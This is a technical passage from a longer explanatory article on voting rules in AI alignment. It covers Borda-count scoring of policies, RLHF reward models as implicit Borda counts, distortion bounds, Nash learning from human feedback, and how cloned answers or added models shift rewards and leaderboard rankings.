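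The proportional veto core is another form of protection, and it extends to groups of agents. A group containing a share s of the agents can block a policy if its members all prefer the same part of the polytope to it and that part exceeds 1 − s of the volume. Thus a third of the agents can block a policy if they all prefer more than two thirds of the polytope to it. In the opposing case, the agent who gets nothing from a pure action prefers practically the whole triangle to it, so that agent can block the Borda winner. No group can block the even mixture. One agent prefers only 5/9 of the triangle to it but would need more than 2/3, and two agents agree on only 2/9 but would need more than 1/3.

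Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, apply the veto core to statements that a language model writes to express what a divided group can agree on. They measure a set of statements by the probability that the model will produce one of them, because there is no polytope of statements whose volume they could measure. Their algorithm samples statements and asks voters for their least favourite. The number of questions needed grows with 1/ε², where ε is the margin of error, and they prove that no algorithm can do fundamentally better. In simulations with preferences generated by ChatGPT, plurality and the Schulze rule, a method based on majority votes, sometimes picked statements far outside the core.

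Chooi and colleagues stress that each group's influence is measured against the distribution of statements, so voters must broadly accept that distribution. In their example, a model writes a neutral summary 99 percent of the time and otherwise insults a minority. Even a small minority can block the insult, because it prefers nearly everything else the model might say. If the model wrote insults half the time, the minority would prefer only half of the model's output to an insult, and would be too small to block one. The polytope's volume plays the same role for policies, but the agents have no say in choosing it.

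### Finding the Borda winner

Computing the winner takes two steps. The first is to estimate each agent's curve Fᵢ, which turns returns into scores. Randomised algorithms can estimate the volume of a polytope in a reasonable time, even in many dimensions. A simpler method is to draw many random policies, calculate the agent's return from each, and find the share of these returns that fall below a given value. With 500,000 draws, the standard error of this share is at most about 0.0007.

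The draws have to be uniform over the polytope, and picking the probability of each action at random doesn't achieve this. For the robot, a policy that spends three quarters of the time in room 1 should score 0.875. If we instead draw the two probabilities of moving uniformly between 0 and 1, it scores 5/6, or about 0.833.

The second step is to find the policy with the highest total. How hard this is depends on the shape of the curves. Each curve is S-shaped, getting steeper up to the agent's most common return and then flattening out. If every agent gets at least its most common return from the winning policy, only the flattening parts matter. The sum of these parts has no local maximum below the global one, so standard convex optimisation finds the best policy quickly.

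When the agents in the three-action cases favour different actions, each curve flattens from the start, and the fast method correctly finds the even mixture. When they oppose different actions, each curve gets steeper all the way to the agent's best return. The fast method then cannot start, because no policy gives all three agents their best return.

For such cases Alamdari and colleagues use a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables are on-off switches. They rescale each agent's returns to run from 0 to 1 and divide the range into steps of width ε. Each agent gets one switch per step, so ten agents and steps of 0.01 give a thousand switches. The program can turn a switch on only if the policy's return reaches that level. Each switch that is on adds the increase in the agent's score over that step, so an agent's switches add up to its score at the highest level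 reached. The solver looks for the policy with the highest total across all agents.

The program finds a policy at least as good as the best one after rounding all returns down to a step. This doesn't guarantee a total close to the true maximum, because a score can rise sharply within one step. The risk is greatest in large problems, where random policies are all about equally good. Suppose there are 243 states that come up equally often whatever the system does, and an agent wants one particular action out of six in each. Its return is the average probability of the right action. Almost every random policy has a return between 0.14 and 0.19, because high and low probabilities in different states average out. With steps of 0.1, the program rounds a return of 0.19 down to 0.1, which lowers the score from nearly 1 to nearly 0.

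Nobody knows whether an efficient algorithm exists for the general case. Alamdari and colleagues suspect that the problem is NP-hard, which would mean that no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. They suspect this because maximising a sum of S-shaped curves is NP-hard in general. The curves here come from volumes, however, so their sum might be easier to maximise.

Under plurality, an agent approves a policy only if it is the best possible for that agent. Finding the policy with the most approvals is NP-hard, and so is finding a good approximation. The proof starts from a known hard problem, finding the largest set of points in a network with no links between them. Each point becomes an agent, and each link becomes a state in which the system must side with one of the two agents at its ends. An agent approves only if the system always sides with it, so two linked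 agents can never both approve. Finding the policy with the most approvals therefore means finding the largest set of unlinked points.

### The warehouse experiment

Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated inspection problem. Each of five warehouses is in a normal, risky or incident stage, which makes 3⁵ = 243 states. At each step the system inspects one warehouse or none, so there are six actions. Inspection returns a warehouse to normal. An uninspected warehouse moves from normal to risky, or from risky to an incident, with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8. An incident lasts until the system inspects that warehouse.

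Each agent cares about certain warehouses and is penalized when one of them has an incident. The base penalty is between 100 and 250, depending on the warehouse. The simulation then multiplies each agent's penalties by a random factor between 0.25 and the number of agents. Every agent also loses 1 for each inspection. In one scenario, five agents each care about a different warehouse. In the other, ten agents care about random sets of warehouses.

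The table gives averages over ten random versions of each scenario. Each agent's return is rescaled to run from 0 to 1 after the rule has chosen its policy. The Gini index measures inequality and is 0 when all agents do equally well. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the returns, so it is high only if no agent does very badly. Under the approval rules, an agent approves a policy if the policy's score is at least 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the rule.

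| Rule | Gini, five agents | Nash welfare, five agents | Gini, ten agents | Nash welfare, ten agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of raw returns | 0.4392 | 0.0502 | 0.2020 | 0.5736 |
| Highest minimum raw return | 0.2864 | 0.2208 | 0.2126 | 0.4655 |
| Approval at 0.8 | 0.1233 | 0.5186 | 0.1352 | 0.6741 |
| Approval at 0.9 | 0.0793 | 0.5286 | 0.1257 | 0.6746 |
| Borda count | 0.0225 | 0.5356 | 0.1029 | 0.6801 |
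| Max-quantile | 0.0188 | 0.5355 | 0.0625 | 0.6474 |

With five agents, the Borda count and the max-quantile rule perform almost equally well. Their Gini indices differ by 0.0037, with standard errors of 0.0024 and 0.0022. With ten agents, max-quantile produces clearly more equal outcomes. The Borda count has slightly higher Nash welfare, but the difference is about the size of the standard errors. The sum of raw returns does worst with five agents because it almost ignores one of them.

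The Borda count gave equal results here, although it sacrificed one agent completely in the opposing case. The size of the problem probably explains the difference. Random policies inspect warehouses haphazardly, so a sensible policy beats nearly all of them for every agent, and all the scores are close to 1. The remaining differences depend on how quickly each curve approaches 1. Alamdari and colleagues fitted a generalised logistic curve, a smooth S-shaped function, to the returns of 500,000 random policies. In the simplified problem with 243 equally common states, if the logistic curve has the right spread, every additional 0.01 or so of return closes nine tenths of the score's remaining distance to 1. An agent's score at a return of 0.30 is then more than 10,000 times further from 1 than at 0.35. The sum of the scores therefore depends almost entirely on the agent furthest behind, so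 the Borda count behaves much like the max-quantile rule.

If this is right, the equality comes partly from the fitted curve, because few if any of the random policies are good enough to show the true shape of the curve near the top. The article also doesn't specify how the random policies were drawn, and the sampling method affects the scores. The experiment used the fast method for the Borda count, after a check that some policy gives every agent at least its most common return, so it didn't test the mixed-integer program on the harder cases.

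Raw returns did poorly largely because of the experiment's design. In the first scenario, the scales were drawn at random from 0.25 to 5, so one agent's penalties could count twenty times as much as another's. The test confirms that adding raw returns is a bad idea when the scales are arbitrary. But dividing each agent's returns by their range or standard deviation would also have removed the arbitrary scales, and the experiment didn't include a sum of rescaled returns. It therefore gives no evidence that volume-based ranks work better than these simpler normalisations.

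Evidence from real preferences is also limited. In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of combining people's decision rules on three real data sets. One method was an ordinary Borda count over the items in each decision, rather than over whole policies. They tested whether each group of voters agreed with a share of the resulting pairwise comparisons at least as large as the group's share of the population. On the original data, the voters were so alike that every method met this standard easily. The methods' results differed only after the researchers selected voters who disagreed more. Among those voters, a new method that averages the angles between people's weightings often did better than the Borda count. A test with ten agents in one simulated environment can't show how often real disagreements are strong enough for the choice of rule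 to matter.

The experiment shows that the calculation is practical at this size. Each rule took less than ten minutes, and drawing the random policies took up to two hours per version on twenty parallel processes. Alamdari and colleagues say that scaling beyond thousands of agents, states and actions will need better algorithms. They also assume that someone has already learned each agent's reward function accurately, and they leave open how to apply the method when the system has to learn how its environment works as it runs.

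## Reward models trained on pairwise comparisons

Ranking policies by volume requires a separate reward function for each agent, but developers of language models usually have only a large collection of choices between two answers, made by many people who each saw a few of the pairs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns these choices into a single reward function, and under ideal conditions that function ranks answers by the Borda count. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), all the leading AI labs use RLHF.

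### From choices to rewards

An annotator sees a prompt and two answers, and picks the better answer. The developer then fits a reward model, which gives each answer x a score r(x). Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person prefers x to y with probability

σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t).

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent and a gap of 3 gives 95 percent. For each comparison, with winner y⁺ and loser y⁻, the loss is

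log(1 + e^−(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻))).

The loss is small if the reward model gave a high probability to the annotator's choice, and large if it gave a low one. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the total loss. The developer then trains the language model to write answers with high rewards, and penalizes it for moving too far from its original probabilities.

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people disagree by chance. If they actually want different things, there may be no scores that fit all their choices, and the scores with the smallest loss are a compromise.

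### Why the compromise is a Borda count

Take one prompt with m possible answers. Suppose that the reward model can give each answer any score, that the number of comparisons is unlimited, and that every pair comes up equally often. Let P(x, y) be the share of annotators who prefer x to y. As r(x) rises, the loss from this pair changes at the rate σ(r(x) − r(y)) − P(x, y). At the minimum, these rates must add up to zero over all the other answers y, so

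sum of σ(r(x) − r(y)) = sum of P(x, y).

The right-hand side, divided by m − 1, is x's rank score averaged over the annotators. Training therefore makes each answer's average predicted win rate equal its average actual win rate.

Adding 1/2 to both sides, as if x had also tied with itself, makes the left-hand side the sum of σ(r(x) − r(y)) over all m answers y, including x. This sum is the same increasing function of r(x) for every answer x, so one answer has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

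This is essentially Halpern and colleagues' proof. They trace the first equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournaments. Anderson and co-authors stated the link to the Borda count in 2009, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell later applied it to RLHF.

In the group of five, where three agents rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A, the fitted rewards are about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C.

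| Preference | Real share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

All three predictions are wrong, but the averages are right, at 60 percent for A, 70 percent for B and 20 percent for C. The reward model predicts that most people prefer B to A, when most prefer A, and more data would not correct this. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) points out that developers end up using a voting rule like this one even when they mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

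The language model's most likely answer doesn't always have the highest reward. In the ideal case, training multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with the answer's reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the original model gives A 60 percent and B and C 20 percent each, and the factor is e^r. B then rises to 29 percent, but A is still well ahead at 65 percent. The Borda count determines which answers' probabilities grow by the largest factor, and the size of that factor depends on the strength of the penalty.

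Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same ideal result. However, *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) shows that DPO violates two axioms about adding voters that the standard probabilistic version of the Borda count satisfies.

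### Where the equivalence stops

The proof assumed that every pair comes up equally often. If some answers come up more often than others, the reward follows Nehring's generalised Borda score, with those frequencies as the weights. In the group of five, A therefore gets the highest reward if C makes up less than a fifth of the answers drawn. A language model usually writes the answers that annotators compare, so its habits help to decide whose preferences prevail. (This also makes reward models sensitive to near-identical answers.)

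The loss must also have a minimum. If every annotator prefers one answer to all the others, the loss keeps falling however high that answer's reward rises, so it has no minimum. The same happens whenever the answers divide into two sets and everyone prefers every answer in one set to every answer in the other. Holliday and colleagues checked 1,399 sets of preferences in CoVal, a data set from OpenAI, and found that the loss had a minimum for 1,320 of them.

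Cleaning the data causes a bigger change. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects replace the annotators' choices with a majority vote on each pair, treating the minority's choices as noise. Every P(x, y) is then 0 or 1, and the sum of P(x, y) is the number of majority contests that x wins. Ranking options by this number is called Copeland's rule. In the group of five, A beats both other options, so A now gets the highest reward. (The loss then has no minimum, but a small penalty on large rewards gives it one and preserves Copeland's order.) A routine step in preparing the data can therefore decide between Borda's and Condorcet's approaches without anyone having discussed the choice.

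If each pair gets only one label, each option's recorded share of the vote is also either 0% or 100%. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Xiao and co-authors that RLHF always favours a Condorcet winner if a single evaluator labels each comparison. But that evaluator may disagree with the majority. In the group of five, a randomly chosen member has a two-in-five chance of preferring B to A.

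Annotators also don't automatically get equal votes. The loss adds up comparisons, so an annotator who labels twice as many has twice the weight. If the five agents stand for five equally large groups of annotators, A overtakes B once each of the three groups that like A best labels over a third more comparisons than each of the other two. Developers often split rankings into pairs, so longer rankings give more pairs and carry more weight. Dividing each annotator's loss by the number of comparisons they made would equalise their total weight, but if they labelled different pairs, the result could still differ from an ordinary Borda count.

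### How a unanimous preference can be reversed

A real reward model calculates scores from features of the text, so it cannot set each answer's score independently. Ge and co-authors proved in 2024 that one answer can therefore get a lower reward than another even when every annotator prefers the first, which never happens with the Borda count.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains an example that needs only two features. The reward model is linear, meaning it multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. Answers a, b and c have features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Suppose two thirds of the annotators want the sum of the features to be high, so they rank the answers a, b, c. The others want the first feature to be low, so they rank them c, b, a.

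In every comparison, two thirds of the annotators prefer the same option, so the best-fitting rewards are evenly spaced, with a as far above b as b is above c. Going from b to a adds 1 to the first feature only, while going from c to b adds 1 to both features. The two steps can raise the reward equally only if the second feature has no weight, so the reward depends only on the first feature and increases with it.

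Suppose each answer also has a near-copy, and the copy of c has features (−0.01, 0.02). The majority prefers the copy to c because its features have a higher sum, and the minority prefers it because its first feature is lower. Yet the copy gets a lower reward than c. The unanimous comparison pushes the weights in the right direction, but the features of the two answers differ so little that it hardly affects the total loss, which depends far more on comparisons between very different answers.

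A more flexible reward model doesn't remove the problem in general. Hollender and Kraiczy construct similar failures for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width and suitably bounded weights. Changing the data helps more. For linear rewards, under some further assumptions, they prove that training respects unanimous preferences if the feature differences between compared answers are all equally large and point equally often in every direction. Even then, the reward can contradict a consistent set of majority preferences.

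This failure arises only when all voters agree that one answer is better than another, which is rare with thousands of annotators. Hollender and Kraiczy are mainly interested in the case where the voters are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, which some developers use to judge answers. One answer can easily be better than another on all of them. The theorem does not show how often real reward models get such cases wrong, especially as developers often train the features along with the weights.

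### How much welfare the comparisons can lose

The Borda count's distortion, its worst-case loss of total utility, is unbounded when rankings reflect utilities exactly. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, get finite bounds by assuming that people choose with some randomness. Each person has utilities between 0 and 1, and prefers x to y with probability

σ(β(u(x) − u(y))).

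The number β measures how reliably choices follow utilities. At β = 0, people are equally likely to choose either option, and when β is large, they almost always choose the one they value more. Randomness in the choices gives some information about strength of preference, because a person who barely prefers x to y will choose y more often than one who strongly prefers x. The analysis also assumes that everyone makes the same number of comparisons, that the data are unlimited, and that each answer can have its own score.

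For the Borda count, Gölz and colleagues proved an upper bound on distortion of order β², and showed that the true figure is at least about β when β is large. In February 2026, *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* nearly closed the gap with an upper bound of

β(1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β).

If each person makes only one comparison, no rule whatsoever can guarantee a distortion below half this amount when there are many options.

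| β | Chance of choosing an option worth 0.1 more | Limit for any rule | Borda, 2025 upper bound | Borda, 2026 upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 1.08 | 1.17 | 2.16 |
| 5 | 62% | 2.53 | 6.42 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 73% | 5.00 | 25.0 | 10.0 |

The newer bound is an improvement only when β is above about 3.8. Below that, the 2025 bound is still the better guarantee.

The limit for any rule comes from a small group whose strong preferences are only partly reflected in the votes. Suppose β is 10 and about one person in 21 values option A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the others value A at 0 and every other option at 0.01. The small group's preferences are 100 times as strong, but each member shifts the votes only 20 times as much, because the probability of choosing the preferred option can't exceed 1. Every pairwise vote is then a tie, so the data can't be used to distinguish A from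 the other options, although A's average utility is five times as high.

Collecting more data from each annotator could help. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to work out how common each type of annotator is. How long annotators take to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

The Borda count looks better under these bounds than under the classical ones, because its guarantee no longer depends on the number of options. Copeland's rule has the same upper bound. Plurality, which does best among deterministic rules in the classical analysis, can do much worse here because similar options split its votes. But *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* also criticises distortion as a measure, since it is a ratio while people choose according to differences in utility. In the example with A, the averages are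 about 0.048 and 0.010, which is a fivefold ratio but a small loss on a scale from 0 to 1.

The penalty for moving away from the original model can make distortion much worse. Gölz and colleagues treat the penalty as a fixed limit on how far the policy may move, and show that the distortion of RLHF can then grow exponentially with β. Suppose β is 10 and nearly everyone values answers A, B and C at 0.1, 0 and 1, while one person in 5,000 values only B. The original model almost never writes C, and the limit prevents the policy from starting to, so the choice is effectively between A and B. On average, A is worth about 500 times as much as B.

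But suppose C appears in all but a tiny fraction of the comparisons, perhaps because a different model wrote the answers. The rewards of A and B then depend almost entirely on how often each beats C. Both nearly always lose to C, but the few people who love B give it the better record, so training moves the model towards B. This example requires a large mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the model can give. Gölz and colleagues do not determine how bad the loss can be without such a mismatch.

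The results also apply to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to users' choices between two models' answers. The leaderboard shows users new and highly ranked models more often, so its ranking may depend partly on which models it pairs.

### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

The main alternative to giving each answer a single score is a maximal lottery, which assigns probabilities to the answers. If one answer is drawn from the maximal lottery and one from any other set of probabilities, on average at least as many agents prefer the maximal lottery's answer as prefer the other. A maximal lottery is the best strategy in a game where two players each name an answer and the winner's payoff is the margin in the pairwise vote.

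If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets all the probability. The group of five therefore gets A, which is why Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend the method. In a perfect cycle, each of the three options gets a third of the probability. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) gives a related reason to randomise: Copeland's rule often produces a tie, whereas a lottery of this kind always exists.

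Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and co-authors introduced in 2024, applies the idea to language models. The developer trains a preference model that takes two answers and predicts how likely a person is to prefer one to the other. Its predictions can form cycles, unlike a reward model's. The preference model then compares the language model's answers with those from versions of itself, and training makes the winning answers more likely. A penalty again keeps the language model close to the original. Without the penalty, the ideal result is a maximal lottery, which wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy, as *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) notes.

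This property leads directly to a bound on distortion. Let U(p) be the average utility of a policy p. Gölz and colleagues show that the share of comparisons p wins against another policy q is at most

1/2 + (β/4)U(p) − (σ(β) − 1/2)U(q).

Let p be the Nash policy and q the best possible one. The Nash policy wins at least half the time, so (β/4)U(p) must be at least (σ(β) − 1/2)U(q). The ratio of U(q) to U(p) is then at most

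(β/4)/(σ(β) − 1/2) = (β/2)(1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β),

or about β/2 when β is large. This equals the limit for any rule in the table, so no method can give a better guarantee from one comparison per person. The bound also holds when the policy must stay close to the original model, as long as the best policy is subject to the same restriction. RLHF has no such protection, because it can base its rewards on comparisons with answers the model will hardly ever give.

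A drawback of Nash learning is that an answer can lose probability when it gains support. Suppose nine agents have these rankings: four A, B, C; three B, C, A; one C, A, B; and one C, B, A. A beats B by one vote, B beats C by five and C beats A by one. The maximal lottery gives A 5/7 of the probability and B and C 1/7 each. If the last agent moves A above B, A's margin over B rises to three. The lottery's expected margin against B must stay at zero, so C, which loses to B, gets more probability to offset A's larger win. A's share falls from 5/7 to 5/9, or from 71 to 56 percent. Under the Borda count, the same change raises A's total from 4.5 to 5.

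Holliday and colleagues prove that Nash learning has this fault exactly when the penalty is below a certain level, while DPO never has it. They also show that Nash learning can produce different models depending on which group's preferences it is trained on first, while DPO does not. Their demonstrations use preferences from CoVal and the output probabilities of real language models.

The method also lacks the Borda count's tendency to favour compromise. In the group of five it always picks A, however much the two agents who rank A last dislike it. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* studies letting each user choose from several answers, and proves that repeated draws from a Nash policy don't achieve its goal of satisfying users with different tastes. For this group, every draw would be A. A developer who chooses Nash learning gets a better worst-case guarantee for average utility, but a bare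 majority that agrees on its favourite answer can decide the outcome alone.

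## What happens when options are added or duplicated

If the group of five chooses between A and B alone, A wins by three votes to two. If C is added and all five agents rank it directly below B, B wins by 3.5 points to 3, although no agent has changed its mind about A and B. C is a clone of B, meaning it is so similar to B that every agent ranks the two next to each other.

### How clones help an option to win

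The three agents who prefer A rank it one step above B, with or without C. The two who prefer B rank C between B and A, so adding C widens their gap from one step to two. B then gains four steps on A from these two agents and loses three from the other three, which puts it one step ahead overall.

With k clones directly below B, the gap for B's supporters grows to k + 1 steps, while the gap for A's supporters stays at one. B wins if 2(k + 1) is greater than 3, so one clone is enough. Overcoming a larger majority takes more clones. If ninety-nine agents out of a hundred prefer A, 98 clones of B produce a tie, and 99 make B win even though only one agent prefers it to A. Voting theorists call this effect teaming. Under plurality, by contrast, clones split the vote, which reduces each one's chance of winning.

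Whoever writes the list of options can make B win without persuading anybody, by adding a slightly worse version of B, such as the same plan at a higher cost. A's supporters can respond by adding worse versions of A. With j clones directly below A and k directly below B, A wins if 3(j + 1) > 2(k + 1). The majority prevails if both sides add the same number of clones, but otherwise the result can depend on who adds more.

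One safeguard is to remove any option that every agent ranks below the same other option. This removes C in the group of five, but a single dissenting agent can stop the rule from working. Suppose B has two clones, C and D. Two of A's supporters rank A, B, C, D and the third ranks A, D, C, B, while B's two supporters rank B, C, D, A. The rule now removes no option, and B still beats A by 3.33 to 3.

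Maskin argues that where an agent ranks third options is evidence of how strongly the agent prefers one option to another. This argument assumes that the observer knows nothing that distinguishes the options. An observer who knows that C is a copy of B already expects C to be next to B in every ranking, so seeing it there adds no evidence about the strength of an agent's preference between A and B.

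In 1987, Nicolaus Tideman proposed immunity to clones as a test of voting rules. His own Ranked Pairs method and the Schulze method both pass it. MacAskill and colleagues rejected both methods for decisions under moral uncertainty because, in the example of the commander with four plans, both switch perversely from D to B, just as her own rule does.

### Near-identical answers in reward learning

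Language models produce clones even when no one is trying to manipulate the result. Halpern and colleagues explain that a model's answers to a prompt tend to cluster around a few substantive replies, each with many versions that differ in wording, order or length. The number of versions annotators see depends as much on how developers sample and filter the answers as on what people want. Reward models rank answers by something close to the Borda count, so the number of versions can affect the rewards.

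If the five agents are instead indifferent between B and C, and a tie counts as half a win, A still wins by 3 to 2.25. But indistinguishable copies can change the winner when there is a third distinct option, because the Borda count averages an option's results against all its opponents, and a copied opponent counts twice.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) uses this effect to prove that standard reward learning is not robust to approximate clones. When a new answer is close enough to an existing one, a robust method gives it almost the same reward as that answer and barely changes the rewards of the existing answers. In the paper's counterexample, 40 percent of annotators prefer a to b to c, 30 percent prefer c to a to b, and 30 percent prefer b to c to a. Annotators choose with some randomness, picking the higher of two answers next to each other in their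 ranking 91 percent of the time. The table gives each answer's share of the vote against every other answer, with one half entered for an answer against itself.

| | Against a | Against b | Against c | Total | Total with a copy of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| b | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| c | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 1.91 |

Duplicating c counts the "against c" column twice. Since b does much better against c than a does, b overtakes a and gets the highest reward.

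Developers can merge exact copies before training. Near-copies are harder to handle, because someone has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as one. Halpern and colleagues note that exact copies don't affect maximal lotteries, but near-copies can, no matter how similar they are.

Procaccia and colleagues also demonstrated the problem with the prompt "Describe Paris". OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote answers about romance, art or food, then simulated annotators whose preferences followed the pattern in the table, with romance as a, art as b and food as c. A reward model trained on 1,000 comparisons gave romance the highest average reward. When a second set of 1,000 comparisons included restaurants as a near-copy of food, art came first. The example shows that the effect can persist in a trained neural network. As Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show how often clones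 matter in real data, because they chose the topics and annotators themselves.

### Weighting answers by the region they represent

Procaccia and colleagues propose a remedy that first turns each answer into a list of numbers, which gives it a position in a space of possible answers. An answer's weight is the share of that space lying closer to it than to any other answer in the data. In training, each comparison counts in proportion to the product of the two answers' weights. The rewards then follow Nehring's generalised Borda score, with these shares as the weights.

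In their illustration, three answers sit at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) of a square with sides of length 1, with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a near-copy of the third answer is added at (0.9, 1), the copy gets a weight of 0.395 and the original's weight falls to 0.025. Together the two have 0.42, not much more than the original had alone, so the other answers lose little. In the Paris example, this weighting kept the average rewards for the three topics roughly the same when restaurants were added to the list.

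The proof that the method is robust assumes people split almost evenly between near-copies. This is reasonable if they choose with some randomness and barely care about the difference. But in the group of five, every agent reliably picks B over C. Suppose A and B start with half the weight each, and C takes half of B's share. B still wins, with 2.875 points to A's 2.75. A wins only if C takes less than two fifths of B's original share. The weighting therefore protects against copies that people can hardly tell apart, but not against a version that everyone recognises as worse.

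Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025) object in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* that this method can give near-copies very unequal weights, such as 0.025 and 0.395. They warn that when a method treats near-copies unequally, an attacker could place copies that take nearly all the weight from the original. This seems most dangerous if the attacker can also influence how annotators label the copies.

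A better formula runs into a conflict between two natural requirements: a cluster of similar answers should have the same total weight however many it contains, and near-copies should get similar weights. Suppose one answer stands alone and three similar ones form a cluster far away. The first requirement gives the cluster half the weight. If its three answers are equally far apart, each should get 1/6. But if two of them are much closer to each other than to the third, they count as copies of a single answer and get 1/8 each, while the third gets 1/4. These weights stay the same as the whole cluster shrinks, so the three answers get unequal weights even when they are nearly identical. Berriaud and Wattenhofer give up the exact total for the cluster. They keep the second requirement, add that a new copy should hardly affect distant answers, and prove that suitable weightings exist in ordinary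 Euclidean space.

Both methods leave the user to decide what counts as close. Stretching the square to twice its width changes the weights of the three corner answers from 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375 to about 0.47, 0.25 and 0.28, although the answers are the same. The weights also depend on the boundaries of the space. Procaccia and colleagues used a high-dimensional cube for the Paris answers and admit that much of it may not correspond to any sensible answer, though a narrower space gave similar results in this case. Halpern and colleagues conclude that, with the method, users have to specify when two answers are close instead of finding duplicates.

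### Leaderboards that add up ranks

Many leaderboards for AI models use the Borda count, with the models as options and the tasks as voters. They rank models by winning rate, the chance that a model beats a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen task. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, give an example with nine tasks in which models 1 and 2 tie for first place with 10 wins each, while model 3 has 7. They then add a fourth model that loses to model 2 on all nine tasks but beats model 1 on three, which puts model 2 ahead by 19 wins to 16 (the article misprints the 16 as 17). The fourth model ranks directly below model 2 on every task, just as C ranks directly below B for every agent.

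Zhang and Hardt then tested eleven real leaderboards, including three from HELM, a large benchmark for language models, and seven from HEIM, its counterpart for image generators. They ranked the top fifth of the models on each leaderboard among themselves and used an algorithm to search for the set of weaker models that would change this order most when added. On more than half of the leaderboards, at least one top model moved by half the length of the ranking or more. On one HEIM leaderboard for image aesthetics, the additions also reversed the order of 40 percent of all pairs.

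HEIM covers only 26 models, so its top fifth has about five, and half the length of that ranking is two places. On the HELM accuracy leaderboard, the top fifth has thirteen models, and the same fraction would be six places. The algorithm also chose the weak models to disrupt the ranking as much as possible, so the results indicate what someone who controls the list could achieve, not how much a ranking typically shifts when new models arrive. The search was approximate, so a more disruptive selection may exist.

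Rankings were usually less stable where the tasks disagreed more, with a correlation of 0.50 or 0.61 depending on the measure of instability. If all tasks ranked the models alike, adding a model could not change the order of the others. Leaderboards combine tasks to cover many different abilities, but this variety also makes their rankings more likely to change when models are added.

Averaging raw scores instead of ranks stops new models from reordering old ones, but makes the result depend on each task's scale. Zhang and Hardt tested this by simulating random labels for part of a task's data, which shrinks the differences between models on that task without changing their order. This is like multiplying one agent's utilities by a number below 1. On the OpenLLM leaderboard, which averages scores, one model moved by 45 percent of the length of the ranking even when every task kept at least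 half its original labels.

Social Foundations of Computation's *BenchBench* (2024), a software package that grew out of this research, lets designers of other benchmarks run similar checks. Adding up ranks remains common. For example, *fNIRSAtlas* (2026), a benchmark for models that classify recordings of brain activity, ranks ten models by their mean rank across 22 tasks. It tests how the ranking changes with fewer tasks, which act as the voters, but that test keeps the set of models fixed.

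A leaderboard could avoid reordering by scoring every model against a fixed set of opponents. New entries would then leave existing scores unchanged, but whoever chose the opponents would have the same influence over the ranking that whoever chooses the list of models has now.

### Splitting an action in two

Fixed opponents and weighted answers are both examples of a more general remedy, putting a measure on the space of possibilities. A measure assigns a size to each region of the space, so listing a possibility twice adds nothing. The sizes that MacAskill and colleagues give to options are a measure, and so is the volume that Alamdari and colleagues use to score an AI system's policies. Describing one action as two can still change a policy's score.

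Take a system with one state and three actions, which an agent values at 1, b and 0, with b somewhere in between. The policies form a triangle, and a share b of its area contains policies that are worse for the agent than always taking the middle action. That policy therefore scores b. Now suppose the designer splits the worst action into two identical ones, such as pressing a useless button with the left or the right hand. The triangle becomes a tetrahedron, and the score of the middle action rises to

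1 − (1 − b)².

If the designer splits the best action instead, the score falls to b². With b = 1/2, the designer can move the score from 0.5 to either 0.75 or 0.25, even though what the system can do and how the agent values it have not changed.

Splitting an action can also change the winning policy. In the earlier case where three agents each favour a different action, the Borda count picks the even mixture, which takes each action a third of the time. Suppose we split agent 1's favourite action into two identical ones with combined probability x. Agent 1's score becomes 3x² − 2x³, and the score of another agent whose favourite has probability y becomes 1 − (1 − y)³.

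| Policy | Total with three actions | Total after the split |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent's favourite a third of the time | 5/3 | 5/3 |
| Only the favourites of agents 2 and 3, half the time each | 3/2 | 7/4 |
| Only agent 1's favourite | 1 | 1 |

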